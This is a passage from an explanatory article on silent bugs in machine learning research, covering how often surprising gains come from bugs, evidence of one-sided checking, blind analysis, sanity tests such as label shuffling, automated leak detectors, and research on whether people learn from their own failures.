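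The machine learning researcher Leo Gao goes further, with a rule of thumb that a surprising result in one's own experiment has an 80% chance of being a bug until shown otherwise. Under the table's assumptions, the chance is at most 71%, because even if no idea ever worked, bugs would account for 2 of every 2.8 large gains and luck for the rest. To reach 80% when 2% of ideas work, about 44% of experiments would need a bug instead of 20%, or a bug would have to produce a large gain about one time in three. If 10% of ideas work, 70% of experiments would need a bug.

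Gao's rates are for results that nobody has checked yet. They would be high for finished work, but a bug in nearly half of all first runs is easy to believe. Errors are common even in published code. The economists Ferman and Finamor cite a mass replication that found coding errors in a quarter of recent studies in leading economics and political science journals, though not every such error changes a conclusion.

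Gao's figure also becomes more plausible as the gain gets larger, because a leak can take a score to 100%, while a sound method can improve it only as far as the problem allows. Suppose a gain is so large that a working idea produces it in only one of 50 sound experiments, luck never produces it, and a bug produces it one time in 20. If 20 of every 100 experiments have bugs and 10% of ideas work, bugs produce one such gain on average and the eight sound experiments with working ideas produce 0.16, so 86% of these gains come from bugs.

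Ronny Kohavi, who ran experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb, gives a similar estimate for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to random groups of visitors and compares how they behave. When colleagues brought him extreme results, he often invoked Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, recalls that "probably 9 out of 10 times" they then found an issue that invalidated the result.

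Neither number comes from a systematic count. Kohavi gave his from memory, and an issue that invalidates a test isn't always a bug. If we also count results due to luck, the corresponding share in the table is 78% when 2% of ideas work.

### Evidence that people check unevenly

Psychologists call the tendency to scrutinize evidence less when it is welcome or expected "disconfirmation bias." *Blind Analysis as a Correction for Confirmatory Bias* (2017) describes it as a form of confirmation bias, despite the name. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) warns computer scientists that they tend to accept an experiment when a change seems to speed up a system, but inspect every step when it seems to slow the system down.

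The most direct test is an experiment by Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*. They built it into a data task for applicants for research positions at the World Bank, and 1,036 took part. The applicants first read about six real trials in which teaching adapted to each pupil's level had raised test scores. They then analyzed data from an invented trial of the same kind in two states.

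As a trap, the data file used the number 99 for missing pupil test scores, which the accompanying data dictionary explained. Candidates who removed the 99s found that the program had practically no effect. Those who left them in found a clear benefit in one state (+0.15 standard deviations) and clear harm in the other (−0.16). Ferman and Finamor randomly chose which state each candidate analyzed first, so the same mistake gave half of them the result they expected and surprised the other half.

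Among candidates who had shown that they could run a regression, 7.8% avoided the trap in the first state when it led to the expected result. The rate was 1.0 percentage point higher when the trap led to the surprising result, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.61). The researchers had preregistered this comparison. Afterward they added a second, counting candidates who missed the problem in the first state but noticed it in the next. About 0.5% did so when the second result was expected, and about 2% when it was surprising. Combining both comparisons gives a difference of 1.4 percentage points, or 18% more detection after a surprising result (*p* = 0.05).

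This evidence is modest, because the effect is small and is borderline even with the added comparison. At these rates, about 92 of every 100 errors that give an expected result would go unnoticed, compared with about 91 of every 100 that give a surprising one. More than nine in ten candidates accepted that a teaching program of a proven kind had done harm. However, they were taking a test, whereas a researcher whose own project has failed may search for weeks. Better coders found the error more often but showed no sign of being less affected by their expectations.

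The experiment also varied only whether a result was expected. The candidates had no reason to want the program to work, and Ferman and Finamor conjecture that people also check results less when they want them to be true. In machine learning, a huge gain is welcome but surprising, so it may still get some checking. A gain of the size the researcher hoped for, like the four points in the flower experiment, is both welcome and expected, and probably gets the least checking.

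Other studies describe the same pattern but measure it less closely. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that testers design and run more tests to confirm that a program works than tests that could make it fail. *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026), a study of how people who work with data find errors, reports that debugging usually began when the output differed from what someone expected. One participant's query returned 200 users instead of the expected 207, and the gap turned out to come from a systematic error in assigning users to channels. If the participant had expected about 200, they probably would not have found the error.

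Physics has a longer record of this problem than machine learning does. Klein and Roodman point out that four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 were all off by about 17 kilometers per second. One speculation, from a later study of these experiments, is that each investigator looked for errors until the result came close to the accepted value, and then stopped.

To see whether this still happened, Klein and Roodman examined about 80 measurements of four quantities in particle physics, such as the lifetime of the neutron. For each measurement, they calculated its distance from the average published before it and from the modern value, in units of the measurement's stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties are right and nothing is biased, the squares of these distances should add up to about 80. The sum was 250 for the modern values but only 131 for the earlier averages,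 so the measurements tended to be closer to the earlier averages than to the modern values. Klein and Roodman caution that they selected the four quantities themselves, and that experiments using the same technique can share an unknown error.

### Hiding the answer until the checks are done

A blind analysis prevents one-sided checking by hiding the answer from the analysts until they have finished their work. Frank Dunnington did this in 1932, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He needed the angle between his electron source and his detector to calculate the ratio. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and avoided learning the true value until the end.

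Physicists now use several methods:

- They can add a secret number to the result. The KTeV experiment, which measured a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, had its software display ±1 × (true value) + *C*. The program chose both the sign and *C* at random, and *C* was typically dozens of times larger than the precision the team was aiming for. Because of the hidden sign, nobody could tell whether a correction had moved the result up or down.
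- They can lock away the part of the data where a signal would appear. After seeing hints of the Higgs boson in 2011, physicists kept the range around the suspected mass out of their analysis of new data until they trusted their model of everything else, according to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*.
- They can add fake signals. At LIGO, the gravitational wave observatory, analysts took their work all the way to preparing a publication before learning whether the signal was real, as Edge's *Blind Analysis* describes.

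Blinding can require only a tiny change to the data. *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI* (Ayres, Ban and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that sorts neutrons by the direction of their spin, about 15,000 in each measurement. Moving three or four of them to the other group is enough to create a convincing false result. The original data stay in secure storage.

In a passage that Christensen quotes, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) ask researchers to debug all programs before seeing any relevant results. Because the researchers don't yet know which results are disappointing, they search as carefully for bugs that raise the answer as for bugs that lower it.

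The researcher in the flower experiment could do something similar by having a program add a secret number between −10 and 10 to the classifier's accuracy. If the screen shows 91%, the researcher can't tell whether the classifier beats the 92% baseline, but can still see whether a change to the code moves the score. The drawback is that the secret number can hide an implausible score, which is a good clue to a bug. A leak that produces 100% might show up as a plausible 93%, and the researcher would have to find it some other way or wait until the secret number is removed at the end.

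Blinding doesn't guarantee that the code is right either. *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026), a study of how gravity distorts the images of galaxies, reports that the team found a bug in one of its programs only after revealing the answer, and had to rerun the final calculation. The lead researchers had also seen the answer by accident late in the project.

The method worked better in a similar survey. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) dropped one group of galaxies that behaved strangely in a test, although the researchers never found the exact cause. Such a decision would normally look suspicious, but they made it before they knew the answer and later showed that it had barely affected the result.

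*The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025) reports that recent surveys of this kind needed few or no changes after the reveal. That is encouraging, but it may partly reflect an unwritten rule described in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), that physicists should change nothing after the reveal unless leaving it alone would make them look stupid. Klein and Roodman are less strict. They see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, and accept corrections as long as the paper says what changed and when.

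The main drawback of blind analysis is that it takes longer. Symmetry notes that it is also harder to design and that some scientists resent the hours they spend on fake data. Klein and Roodman reply that in their examples the work slowed down only because people checked more carefully before the results were revealed. They take more seriously the objection that researchers can miss something obvious in data they aren't looking at. One physicist described searching for a rare decay of a particle called the pion. An earlier experiment had put the decay's frequency at no more than about one in a million, so his team concentrated on reducing background noise. Then they heard that another laboratory had seen the decay about 100 times as often as that limit. He changed one setting and saw the signal, which the team could have seen on the first day.

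MacCoun and Perlmutter also argue that researchers who need desirable results have little incentive to adopt blinding, because it makes those results harder to get.

### The cost of too much suspicion

Poldrack's principle is a reason to search for a bug, but researchers can easily misuse it to dismiss a finding. If 10% of ideas work, a researcher who rejects every large gain in the example avoids two bugs and one lucky result but loses four real discoveries. Even by Gao's estimate, one in five surprising results is not caused by a bug.

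Checking only the good results also creates a bias. In the example with 20 bugs, researchers who did this would remove the ten bugs that raise the score and keep the ten that lower it. Good ideas would look worse than they are, and researchers would abandon some of them. This error is hard to discover later, because few people return to a method that seems to have failed.

In a comment on Poldrack's post, Johan Carlin writes that he tends to assume negative results are correct, and has to make himself check them when he would rather look at something more encouraging. Ferman and Finamor see the same danger in placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there should be none. A bug that hides a real effect makes such a test come out as expected, so researchers may take the result as confirmation that their method is sound.

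Finally, checking has to end at some point. Suppose that each thorough search finds four out of five of the remaining bugs. The share of large gains due to bugs then falls as follows:

| Searches | If 10% of ideas work | If 2% of ideas work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 56% |
| One | 8% | 20% |
| Two | 2% | 5% |
| Three | 0.3% | 1% |

The first search is clearly worth the effort, and the third seldom is unless a great deal depends on the result. The calculation is also optimistic, since a second search by the same person will tend to miss the same bugs. Debugging also doesn't remove lucky results. If 2% of ideas work, luck accounts for about half of the large gains that remain once every bug is gone, and only a new run or new data can reveal which gains were lucky.

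Gao acknowledges that careful testing slows research down a lot, and that he doesn't know the right balance. The scientists interviewed for *The lab management practices of “Research Exemplars” that foster research rigor*, chosen as models of good practice, recommended digging into expected results as well as unexpected ones. One had only ever published results that other people had independently replicated at least twice. Few machine learning projects could do that for every result, but a researcher can at least choose the checks before seeing the score and run the same ones whether it is good or bad.

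## Tests that expose a silent bug

Since the right score is normally unknown, most tests for silent bugs change the experiment so that the right score is known. If the labels are random, for example, the score should be at chance level, and anything higher points to a bug.

### Shuffling the labels

In a label-shuffle test, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the examples and reruns the whole experiment, usually many times. Poldrack demonstrates this with two programs that differ in a single line. Both are nearest-neighbor classifiers, like the one in the gzip study, and split the data into four parts for cross-validation. The correct program trains on three parts and tests on the fourth, while the faulty one trains on all four, including the test part.

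| Program | Accuracy with the real labels | Average accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 68% | about 51% |
| Faulty | about 80% | about 69% |

Neither score looks wrong with the real labels. When the labels are shuffled, a correct program should score 50% because the two classes are equally common, so the faulty program's 69% reveals the leak.

By default, the classifier uses the five nearest training examples. In the faulty program, one of these is the test example itself, with its own label, so the prediction is right if at least two of the other four have the same label. For random labels, the probability of that is 11/16, or 68.75%, which explains the 69%.

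Poldrack shuffled the labels 10,000 times. One shuffle can be misleading when the test set is small. With the 75 test flowers, a shuffled score has a standard deviation of about 5.4 percentage points around the expected 33%, so a single score of 40% could easily be chance. The average of 100 shuffles is about ten times more precise. That many runs may take too much compute for a large model, but with 10,000 test examples and two equal classes, the score from a single run has a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point.

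Chance level also depends on the data. When one class is rare, as in the civil war data, accuracy can stay high even with shuffled labels. AUC is easier to interpret in such cases because it should fall to 0.5.

### What shuffling misses

A shuffled-label test can miss duplicated records. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and 30% of the test records also appear in the training data. A model that memorizes its training records gets those 30% right. If the researcher shuffles the labels record by record, the two copies of a record get their new labels independently. The label the model memorized for one copy is then right for the other only half the time, so the score is 50% and the leak goes unnoticed. To detect the leak, the researcher has to give all copies of a record the same new label. The memorized labels are then right for the duplicated 30%, and half of the rest are right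 by chance, so the score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%.

Several records from one person cause the same problem. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes classifiers meant to recognize autism from children's movements. When the researchers split the data by record instead of by child, a classifier could identify which child a record came from with 100% accuracy. They then shuffled the diagnoses among the children, keeping the same label on all of a child's records, and confirmed that recognizing individual children had inflated the scores. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* applies this method to Parkinson's disease. The method does not work directly if a person's label can change, for example from mild to severe disease. Poldrack gives a similar warning about data that include related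 participants.

The shuffle also has to come before any step that uses the labels, such as some kinds of normalization. If a program uses the labels to adjust the measurements, it leaves traces of them in the data. Shuffling only after that step hides the bug, because the traces don't match the new labels and the score falls to chance level. When the researcher shuffles first, the traces come from the shuffled labels, so the model can learn them and the score stays above chance. The same goes for filling in missing values and choosing features.

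Even an early shuffle can miss an artificial signal that does not come from the labels themselves, as in the cancer microbiome data. *Confound-leakage* describes a test for such cases. The researcher shuffles the measurements among the samples but leaves in place each sample's label and whatever the program corrects for, such as the sequencing center. The shuffled measurements contain no information about the labels, so a score above chance after the correction must come from the correction itself.

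Shuffling also doesn't reveal a feature that stands in for the answer. In the blood pressure example, the drug column no longer matches the shuffled diagnoses, so the score falls to chance just as it would with a legitimate feature. The test usually misses bugs that only lower the score, too.

### Simple models and simulated data

A researcher can also keep the real labels and replace the model with one whose behavior is easy to predict. Duvenaud (2013), in *Sanity Checks*, recommends always including three:

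- A model that guesses at random should score at chance level. If it does better, the scoring code has a bug. Under the gzip study's tie rule, two random guesses would have scored 44% on four equally common classes, instead of 25%.
- A model that always gives the most common answer shows whether the problem is too easy for a high score to mean much.
- A model that copies the label of the single most similar training example can reveal a bad split, because it does suspiciously well when test records also appear in the training data, as in the gzip study.

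He also suggests running every method on a dataset that is trivial to predict, where a low score reveals a major bug, and on one with no signal.

These tests don't require reading the code, but some bugs are easier to find by looking at the data on its way to the model. Duvenaud shows a program from a published study of how prawns move in groups. One line should have thinned out the measurements within each of 102 experiments. Instead it threw away every second experiment, and because it ran in a loop, only one experiment was left. Printing the number of experiments would have exposed the bug. The researchers later fixed the error and republished the study. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy recommends displaying the examples and labels exactly as they enter the model, after all processing. He writes that this has revealed problems more times than he can count.

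For a program that estimates quantities instead of predicting labels, Poldrack recommends simulating data from known values and checking that the program recovers them. He did this for a model that uses people's behavior in simple tasks to estimate how they make decisions. He required a correlation of at least 0.9 between the true and estimated values, a threshold he calls arbitrary, and set the test to run automatically after every code change.

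The test passed on his computer but failed on the server because a newer version of the software package had changed the meaning of some settings in the simulation. So a failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the program being tested is wrong. A passing test can also miss errors. If every estimate is double the true value, the correlation is still perfect, so it helps to compare the values themselves. Tests on simulated data also can't detect mislabeled or duplicated records in the real data. A commenter on Poldrack's post, who used to work in physics, describes a partial remedy in which his experiments also measured known quantities as a check on the real data.

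### The first loss and a single batch

Some tests take only seconds because they need little or no training. An untrained classifier has not learned to favor any class, so it should give each of *C* classes a probability of about 1/*C*. Its cross-entropy loss should start near ln *C*, or about 2.30 for ten classes. A very different starting loss suggests an error in the loss calculation or in the model's starting weights.

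The rule has exceptions. Gwardys found that two widely used image models start at two to six times ln *C* because of questionable default settings, so his tool only gives a warning. An already trained model should start much lower, so a high first loss can reveal a bug. Wen and colleagues describe a language model that started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 because the program had swapped the rows and columns of some weight tables while loading them. Spreading the probability evenly over 200,000 tokens would have given a loss of only 12.2. The tables were square, so their shapes still fit. The loss then fell during training, and the run passed the stability checks.

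But a correct first loss is weak evidence that the labels are right, because an untrained model's loss is about ln *C* whichever labels it gets. Checking the first loss also doesn't reveal the averaging error in gradient accumulation. Before training, all tokens have roughly the same loss, so the faulty and correct averages are nearly equal.

Another of Karpathy's tests is to train on one batch of a few examples, perhaps just two, until the loss is close to zero. A large enough model should be able to memorize them, and if it can't, there is a bug. Gwardys tried a looser version on working models into which he had put 17 kinds of bug, requiring only that the loss fall by at least 10% within 100 steps. It caught 24% of the bugs in the first 103 models and 22% in another 191. It was good at finding bugs that stop learning altogether, such as a step size of zero (89%), but found none of the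 cases in which the model mixed up different examples in a batch. Karpathy's stricter requirement might catch somewhat more, but it would still miss wrong labels, because a model can memorize those as easily as correct ones.

Gwardys replaces one example in a batch and checks that the outputs for the others stay the same, to find bugs that mix up examples. His tool combines this check with 17 others. It caught 78% of the bugs in the 191 additional models and raised an alarm for 6% of the unmodified models, though several of these alarms were for real bugs.

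Real bugs are harder to detect than these planted ones. Of 28 reported PyTorch bugs that other researchers had reproduced, nine were silent, and only three of those were of a kind the tool could detect. The other six included a program that shuffled the inputs and labels separately and one that calculated accuracy incorrectly. Gwardys concludes that most real silent bugs are in the code around the model, where tests of the model alone cannot detect them.

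### Taking away the input or the claimed cause

Karpathy also trains a model with all its inputs set to zero. This model should do worse than one trained on the real inputs. The flower classifier, for example, should get about 33% with its measurements zeroed. If the zero-input model does as well as the real one, the real one has learned nothing from its input. If the zero-input model beats the best constant guess, information about the labels is reaching it some other way.

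To test the steps that run before the model, the researcher has to blank the original data and let the rest of the program run as usual. Putting zeros in just before the model would also erase anything those steps added. The all-zero table in the cancer microbiome case served as this kind of test.

A more specific test is to remove whatever supposedly causes the good result. If a study claims that diet records predict high blood pressure, the model's score should fall without them. If the score stays high, something else explains it, perhaps the column listing patients' drugs. Karpathy advises stating a concrete hypothesis before each experiment, which makes it harder to explain away an unexpected result afterward. He also adds new parts to a model one at a time and checks that each brings the expected gain.

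This test also provides a good baseline. The version without the new part runs on the same code as the full version, so a bug in separate baseline software can't create the difference between them. But the expected drop doesn't prove the claim. If the diet records contain a leak, removing them also removes the leak, and the score falls as the researcher predicted.

### Writing the program a second time

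The most thorough test is to have someone else rewrite the program from its description and then compare the two versions. The comparison should preferably be example by example, because errors can cancel out in an average. For a language model, this can mean comparing individual training steps. Comparing loss curves is not enough. *TTrace* (2025) shows a training program with a silent bug whose loss stayed close to a correct program's for many steps.

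Wen and colleagues check each part of a training run against a reference that does not come from the code under test, such as the model's official files or a separate calculation in higher precision. They first found 29 of their 32 silent problems through these comparisons. At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training. In one case, the loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed stayed exactly the same, probably because the number format was too coarse for such small changes.

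Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, so the researcher has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Wen and colleagues measure the ordinary noise and set the limit for their comparison of training steps at four times that amount. Runs without a known defect differed by as much as 3.44 times the noise. Where a tolerance could hide an error, they put that error into a copy of the data and accept the check only if it catches the error. Researchers could try out any of the tests in this section the same way.

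A second program can give the same wrong answer as the first if both use the same faulty library function or mislabeled file. Sometimes there is nothing independent to compare with, as with the layers of one of the five models Wen and colleagues tested. When two programs give different answers, someone still has to find out which is wrong.

### Programs that look for bugs

Researchers have built several automatic detectors. Their quality depends on precision, the share of warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of actual errors they find.

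*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that finds data leakage by reading code without running it. It traces data from the file to the commands that train and test the model, and checks for three kinds of leakage: the same rows in both the training and test sets, processing steps that combine the two sets, and repeated use of the same test data to choose between models. The researchers tested it on notebooks (documents that combine code and results) that they had labeled by hand. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct (97.6% precision), and it found 40 of the 59 leaks (67.8% recall).

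The detector raised warnings for nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks, including 16% of the tutorials. The most common warning was about repeated use of test data, and some of these warnings may be wrong because the final test could have happened outside the notebook. The detector cannot catch a feature that stands in for the answer or a bad split of related records, because recognizing either requires knowing what the data mean.

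scicode-lint, the program by Samsonau, instead has a small language model answer 66 prepared questions about the code. On the notebooks that Yang and colleagues had labeled, it found every leak through joint processing, with a precision of 65%. It found only 18% of the cases of repeated testing and none of the overlaps between training and test data. On code from published papers, its precision for all kinds of problems was 62%, and 54% on papers that had played no part in refining the questions. Another language model judged these warnings, so the figures are less certain than those based on human labels. For the most serious category, which includes leakage, only 5 of 21 warnings were correct. A researcher can use such a list as a starting point but has to check every item.

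Meijer, Ohl and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Lost in the Woods?*, describe dille, a tool that checks programs that use random forests. It uses both the code and summary statistics about the data. One error it looks for is converting categories to numbers separately in the training and test data. "No" and "Yes" in the training data may become 0 and 1, but in a test file with only "Yes", "Yes" becomes 0. The reported precision is 91%, based on a hand check of just 37 warnings. The researchers did not measure recall.

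The article's summary estimates that silent faults affect 12% to 18% of notebooks that use random forests, though the counts in the article give 10% to 18%. Both ranges leave out missing random seeds, which make a result hard to repeat but not necessarily wrong. Many of the remaining faults are questionable settings rather than errors in the score, so the estimate does not mean that 12% to 18% of the results are false.

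Other detectors watch the program while it runs. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which learns rules from training programs that work correctly. One rule is that an update step must change the model's weights. Another is that copies of the same weights on different GPUs must stay identical. A bug broke the second rule during the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, and its developers took ten days to notice. In a small reproduction of the bug, TrainCheck found the problem in the third training step, one step after it began.

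TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one step, while programs that monitored the loss, accuracy and similar signals caught two. Its false positive rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. The two errors it missed, one that made training stop too early and one that damaged a saved copy of the model, were in values it does not track. It checks only how training runs, not whether the experiment makes sense, so a program that trains without errors on leaked data could pass.

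### Which test finds which error

The table compares the tests on examples of the four kinds of error. "Maybe" means the result depends on the details. Shuffled labels expose copied records only if all copies get the same new label. Simulated data expose only errors that the program makes. A rewritten program exposes errors in the data only if it starts from the original records. No test has a "yes" in every row. The first-loss and single-batch tests find none of these errors, because they mainly show whether a model can learn at all.

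| Error | Shuffled labels | Simulated data | First loss or single batch | Blank inputs | Claimed cause removed | Rewritten program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage: features chosen using all the data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leakage: same records in training and test data | Maybe | Maybe | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Leakage: a feature that stands in for the answer | No | No | No | No | Maybe | No |
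| Normalization: the cancer microbiome data | No | Maybe | No | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Normalization: loss averaged over unequal pieces | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Labels: test labels off by one row | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Scoring: the tie rule in the gzip study | Yes | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |

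## Whether the habit of distrust comes from finding one's own bugs

Many of these tests are cheap, but a researcher will run them on a good result only if they suspect that it may be wrong. A popular explanation is that this suspicion comes from experience. Someone finds a bug behind a result they had believed, perhaps one they had already shown to colleagues, and is warier of good results from then on. This explanation can mean three different things:

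- Finding one's own bugs can teach distrust.
- Nothing else can teach it.
- Other things can teach it, but most researchers in fact learn it from their own bugs.

One convincing case would show that finding one's own bugs can teach distrust, and one researcher who learned it another way would show that bugs are not the only source. Finding the main source would require comparing many researchers. No published study appears to have tested any of these claims on machine learning researchers. The evidence is what some of them say about themselves, plus research on students, surgeons and people who answer online quizzes.

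### What researchers say

Duvenaud comes closest to describing the experience. He opened his 2013 talk with the bug he had published in the prawn study, and joked that the lesson was never to release your code. He told the audience that their code would have bugs too, and put his own rate at about one per line. He bases the checks he recommends on that expectation.

But he does not say that the prawn bug made him suspicious, and his other examples are other people's mistakes. A computer vision group at Oxford had to retract work in 2009 because its training set included test cases. A member of his lab almost left results out of a conference paper because a sign error in the plots made them look bad.

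Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers, compares a researcher's judgment to a neural network that starts out poor and improves with data, where each decision whose outcome the researcher sees is a data point. Researchers find out within minutes or days whether a debugging decision was right, so they get better at debugging much faster than at choosing projects, where finding out can take months. Nanda has often mentored people too attached to flawed ideas, and says that seeing some of those ideas fail tends to help a lot.

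This supports learning from experience, though Nanda is talking more about failed ideas than bugs. He also says a mentor is perhaps what speeds up learning the most, because a mentor can give feedback without waiting for an experiment. He doubts that people can just decide to be more skeptical, since those who lack skepticism don't notice that they lack it. He recommends making the checks a fixed part of the research process.

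Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, mostly offers advice, though he also describes a project in which a language model's reasoning was accidentally turned off. He most often tells junior colleagues to do quick sanity checks, such as reading a typical example and a few outliers, or counting how many of an AI agent's actions succeeded. He also once taught an introductory AI class, and estimates that working through a tiny example by hand would have caught about half of the bugs students brought him. His advice is meant to help people avoid some of the mistakes they would otherwise have learned from.

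In *Zen and the Art of Machine Learning Research*, the AI researcher Morris (2026) writes that nobody directly teaches people to do AI research. They learn by reading and by building things, and need both. He recommends trying to solve a problem oneself and turning to the literature only after running out of ideas. His advice is about research ability in general, and distrust is only part of that. Morris also sees a danger in experience, writing that many researchers who started before the era of very large models still design methods that work on a small scale but will obviously fail on a large one.

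Leo Gao's estimate that 80% of surprising results are bugs comes from a list of lessons from his own research. One reader, who had spent half a year learning machine learning intensively, replied with a list of bugs from that time. In several experiments, the reader had incorrectly set up the attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to one another) and had concluded that attention doesn't do much, only later finding the bug.

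Not everyone describes such a history. A young researcher who interviewed Nanda and several others about research skill asked why beginners read too much into their evidence. The interviewees usually answered that many people need only one round of peer review to become careful enough, and that some are careful from the start. This account is secondhand and based on a handful of conversations, but if it is even partly right, people can learn distrust without a painful bug of their own.

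There is reason to be cautious about stories of learning from mistakes. HealthDay's *Failure's 'Benefits' Might Be Overrated* reports that people vastly overestimate how many prospective nurses, lawyers and teachers pass a licensing exam after failing it, and that nurses tended to overestimate how much their colleagues would learn from a past error. People who expect to learn from failure may credit their own failures with lessons they learned elsewhere.

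### Evidence that mistakes can teach

Psychologists have found that people remember a correction better if they were confident in their wrong answer. They call this the hypercorrection effect. In a typical experiment, participants answer general knowledge questions, rate their confidence, see the right answers and later take the test again.

*Memory and truth* reports an average correlation (gamma) of 0.26 between a participant's confidence in an error and later success in giving the correct answer. This means that when a participant remembered the correction for only one of two errors made with different confidence, it was the more confident error about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence and later success were unrelated. The effect is real but moderate, and it is based on 24 people.

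A researcher who was sure of a 96% accuracy and then finds a leak is in a similar position, and will probably remember that leak. But the effect was at least as large (0.40) when the experimenters gave participants a *false* answer as the correction to their error, so confident people remembered what surprised them whether or not it was true. A researcher who blames a strange result on the wrong line of code could remember the wrong lesson just as well. The experiment also measures memory for single facts, and a researcher who remembers one leak might not be suspicious of the next good result, which may have a different cause.

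Research on error management training is more relevant to that step. Trainees learn a skill, often the use of a computer program, by exploring with little guidance, and instructors tell them that errors are a useful part of learning. A comparison group follows step-by-step instructions that prevent most errors. When Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 such studies in 2008, the trainees who made errors did better by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The advantage was 0.20 on tasks like those in the training and 0.80 on different tasks. This suggests that lessons from errors can carry over to unfamiliar problems, as a general distrust of good scores would have to.

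In a related method called productive failure, students try to solve a problem before they are taught how. They usually fail, and then a teacher explains the solution. In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur analyzed 53 studies and found that students who tried the problem first did better than those who had the lesson first, by 0.36 standard deviations. But a 2024 attempt to repeat one of the findings with a different topic, reasoning about probabilities, found no benefit, according to FORRT's *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*.

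These results make it plausible that people can learn distrust from bugs. Unlike someone with a silent bug, however, the learners in all of these studies get a signal that they were wrong, either because the program visibly does the wrong thing or because the teacher gives the correct answer.

### Bugs that nobody finds

Researchers can't learn to be careful from a bug that nobody finds, and if the bug raises the score, it may make them less careful. They get a good result, publish it, perhaps win praise for it, and have one more reason to trust their own way of working.

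The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments, from "wicked" ones, where the feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients, so each new case gave him more reason for confidence while misleading him about his skill.

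One-sided checking makes machine learning a wicked environment. In the earlier example with 20 bugs, the researchers find only the ten that lower a score. Every bug they have found was behind a bad result, and they have never seen a good result turn out to be wrong. The obvious lesson is to distrust *bad* results, so a researcher can become more one-sided over years of debugging.

To learn the other lesson, a researcher has to find a bug that made a result look better, and one-sided checking makes that unlikely. Often somebody else finds it. Outsiders found the errors in the gzip study, the Duke predictors and the cancer microbiome data, and in all three cases the original researchers defended their results, at least at first. The disputes helped make these cases known, so they are not typical. Researchers who quietly correct a mistake, as Duvenaud's group did, attract less attention and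 may learn more.

### Surgeons and their failures

The best-known evidence against the idea that people learn from their own failures comes from heart surgery. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 Massachusetts surgeons from 1999 to 2009 as they took up a new kind of bypass operation, performed while the heart is still beating. The data cover 6,516 operations. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in the hospital afterward, which happened in about 3% of cases.

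The researchers estimated how a patient's odds of dying depend on the surgeon's earlier successes and failures and on those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, and for lasting differences between surgeons, hospitals and time periods. The table converts their main estimates into percentages.

| One more earlier case | Change in the odds of death | Statistical significance |
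|---|---|---|
| Own failure | +19% | *p* < 0.05 |
| Own success | −0.7% | *p* < 0.05 |
| A colleague's failure | −3.5% | *p* < 0.10 |
| A colleague's success | 0.0% | not significant |

The surgeons did worse after their own failures and somewhat better after their colleagues' failures. They still improved with practice overall. At a death rate of 3%, there are about 32 successes for every failure, and those 33 operations together lower the odds of death by about 6%.

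KC and colleagues explain the pattern by how people assign blame. People tend to attribute other people's failures to what those people did, but their own to bad luck or a difficult case, so they see nothing to learn from their own. A researcher who blames a bug on a confusing software library would be doing the same. However, KC and colleagues did not observe what the surgeons thought, and they say they cannot identify the mechanism. They also cannot rule out that some surgeons began taking sicker patients in ways the records do not show. Such a surgeon would have more deaths both before and after any given date, which would look like a failure to learn.

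A further result fits better with the idea that bugs teach. The more successes a surgeon had, the less a failure harmed their later results. In the model that includes this interaction, a failure is associated with better later results once a surgeon has had about 276 successful operations. Few of the surgeons can have reached that number, since they averaged 92 operations each. Still, the result suggests that people may need to know how a task normally goes before they can learn from a failure. A beginner who has never had a working experiment may not be able to tell how a bug has affected one.

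One of the authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of data fraud in other papers, which she denies. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that six researchers had asked 143 of her co-authors who collected the data for their joint work. The resulting website, Many Co-Authors, publishes the answers without vetting them. The accusations do not concern the surgeon study, but they make independent evidence more valuable.

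Some evidence is more favorable to learning from failure. Davis's *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* describes a study by Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park of more than 300 heart surgeons in 133 California hospitals between 2003 and 2018. The surgeons improved as their own failures accumulated, up to a point, and then got worse. Surgeons with elite training or certified expertise reached that point later. Lee and Park attribute this pattern to two effects of each failure: it gives surgeons something to learn from, but it also reduces their motivation to learn.

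One study finds harm from a surgeon's own failures, while the other finds a benefit that eventually turns into harm. The studies covered different operations, and it is hard to say which is the better guide to other kinds of work.

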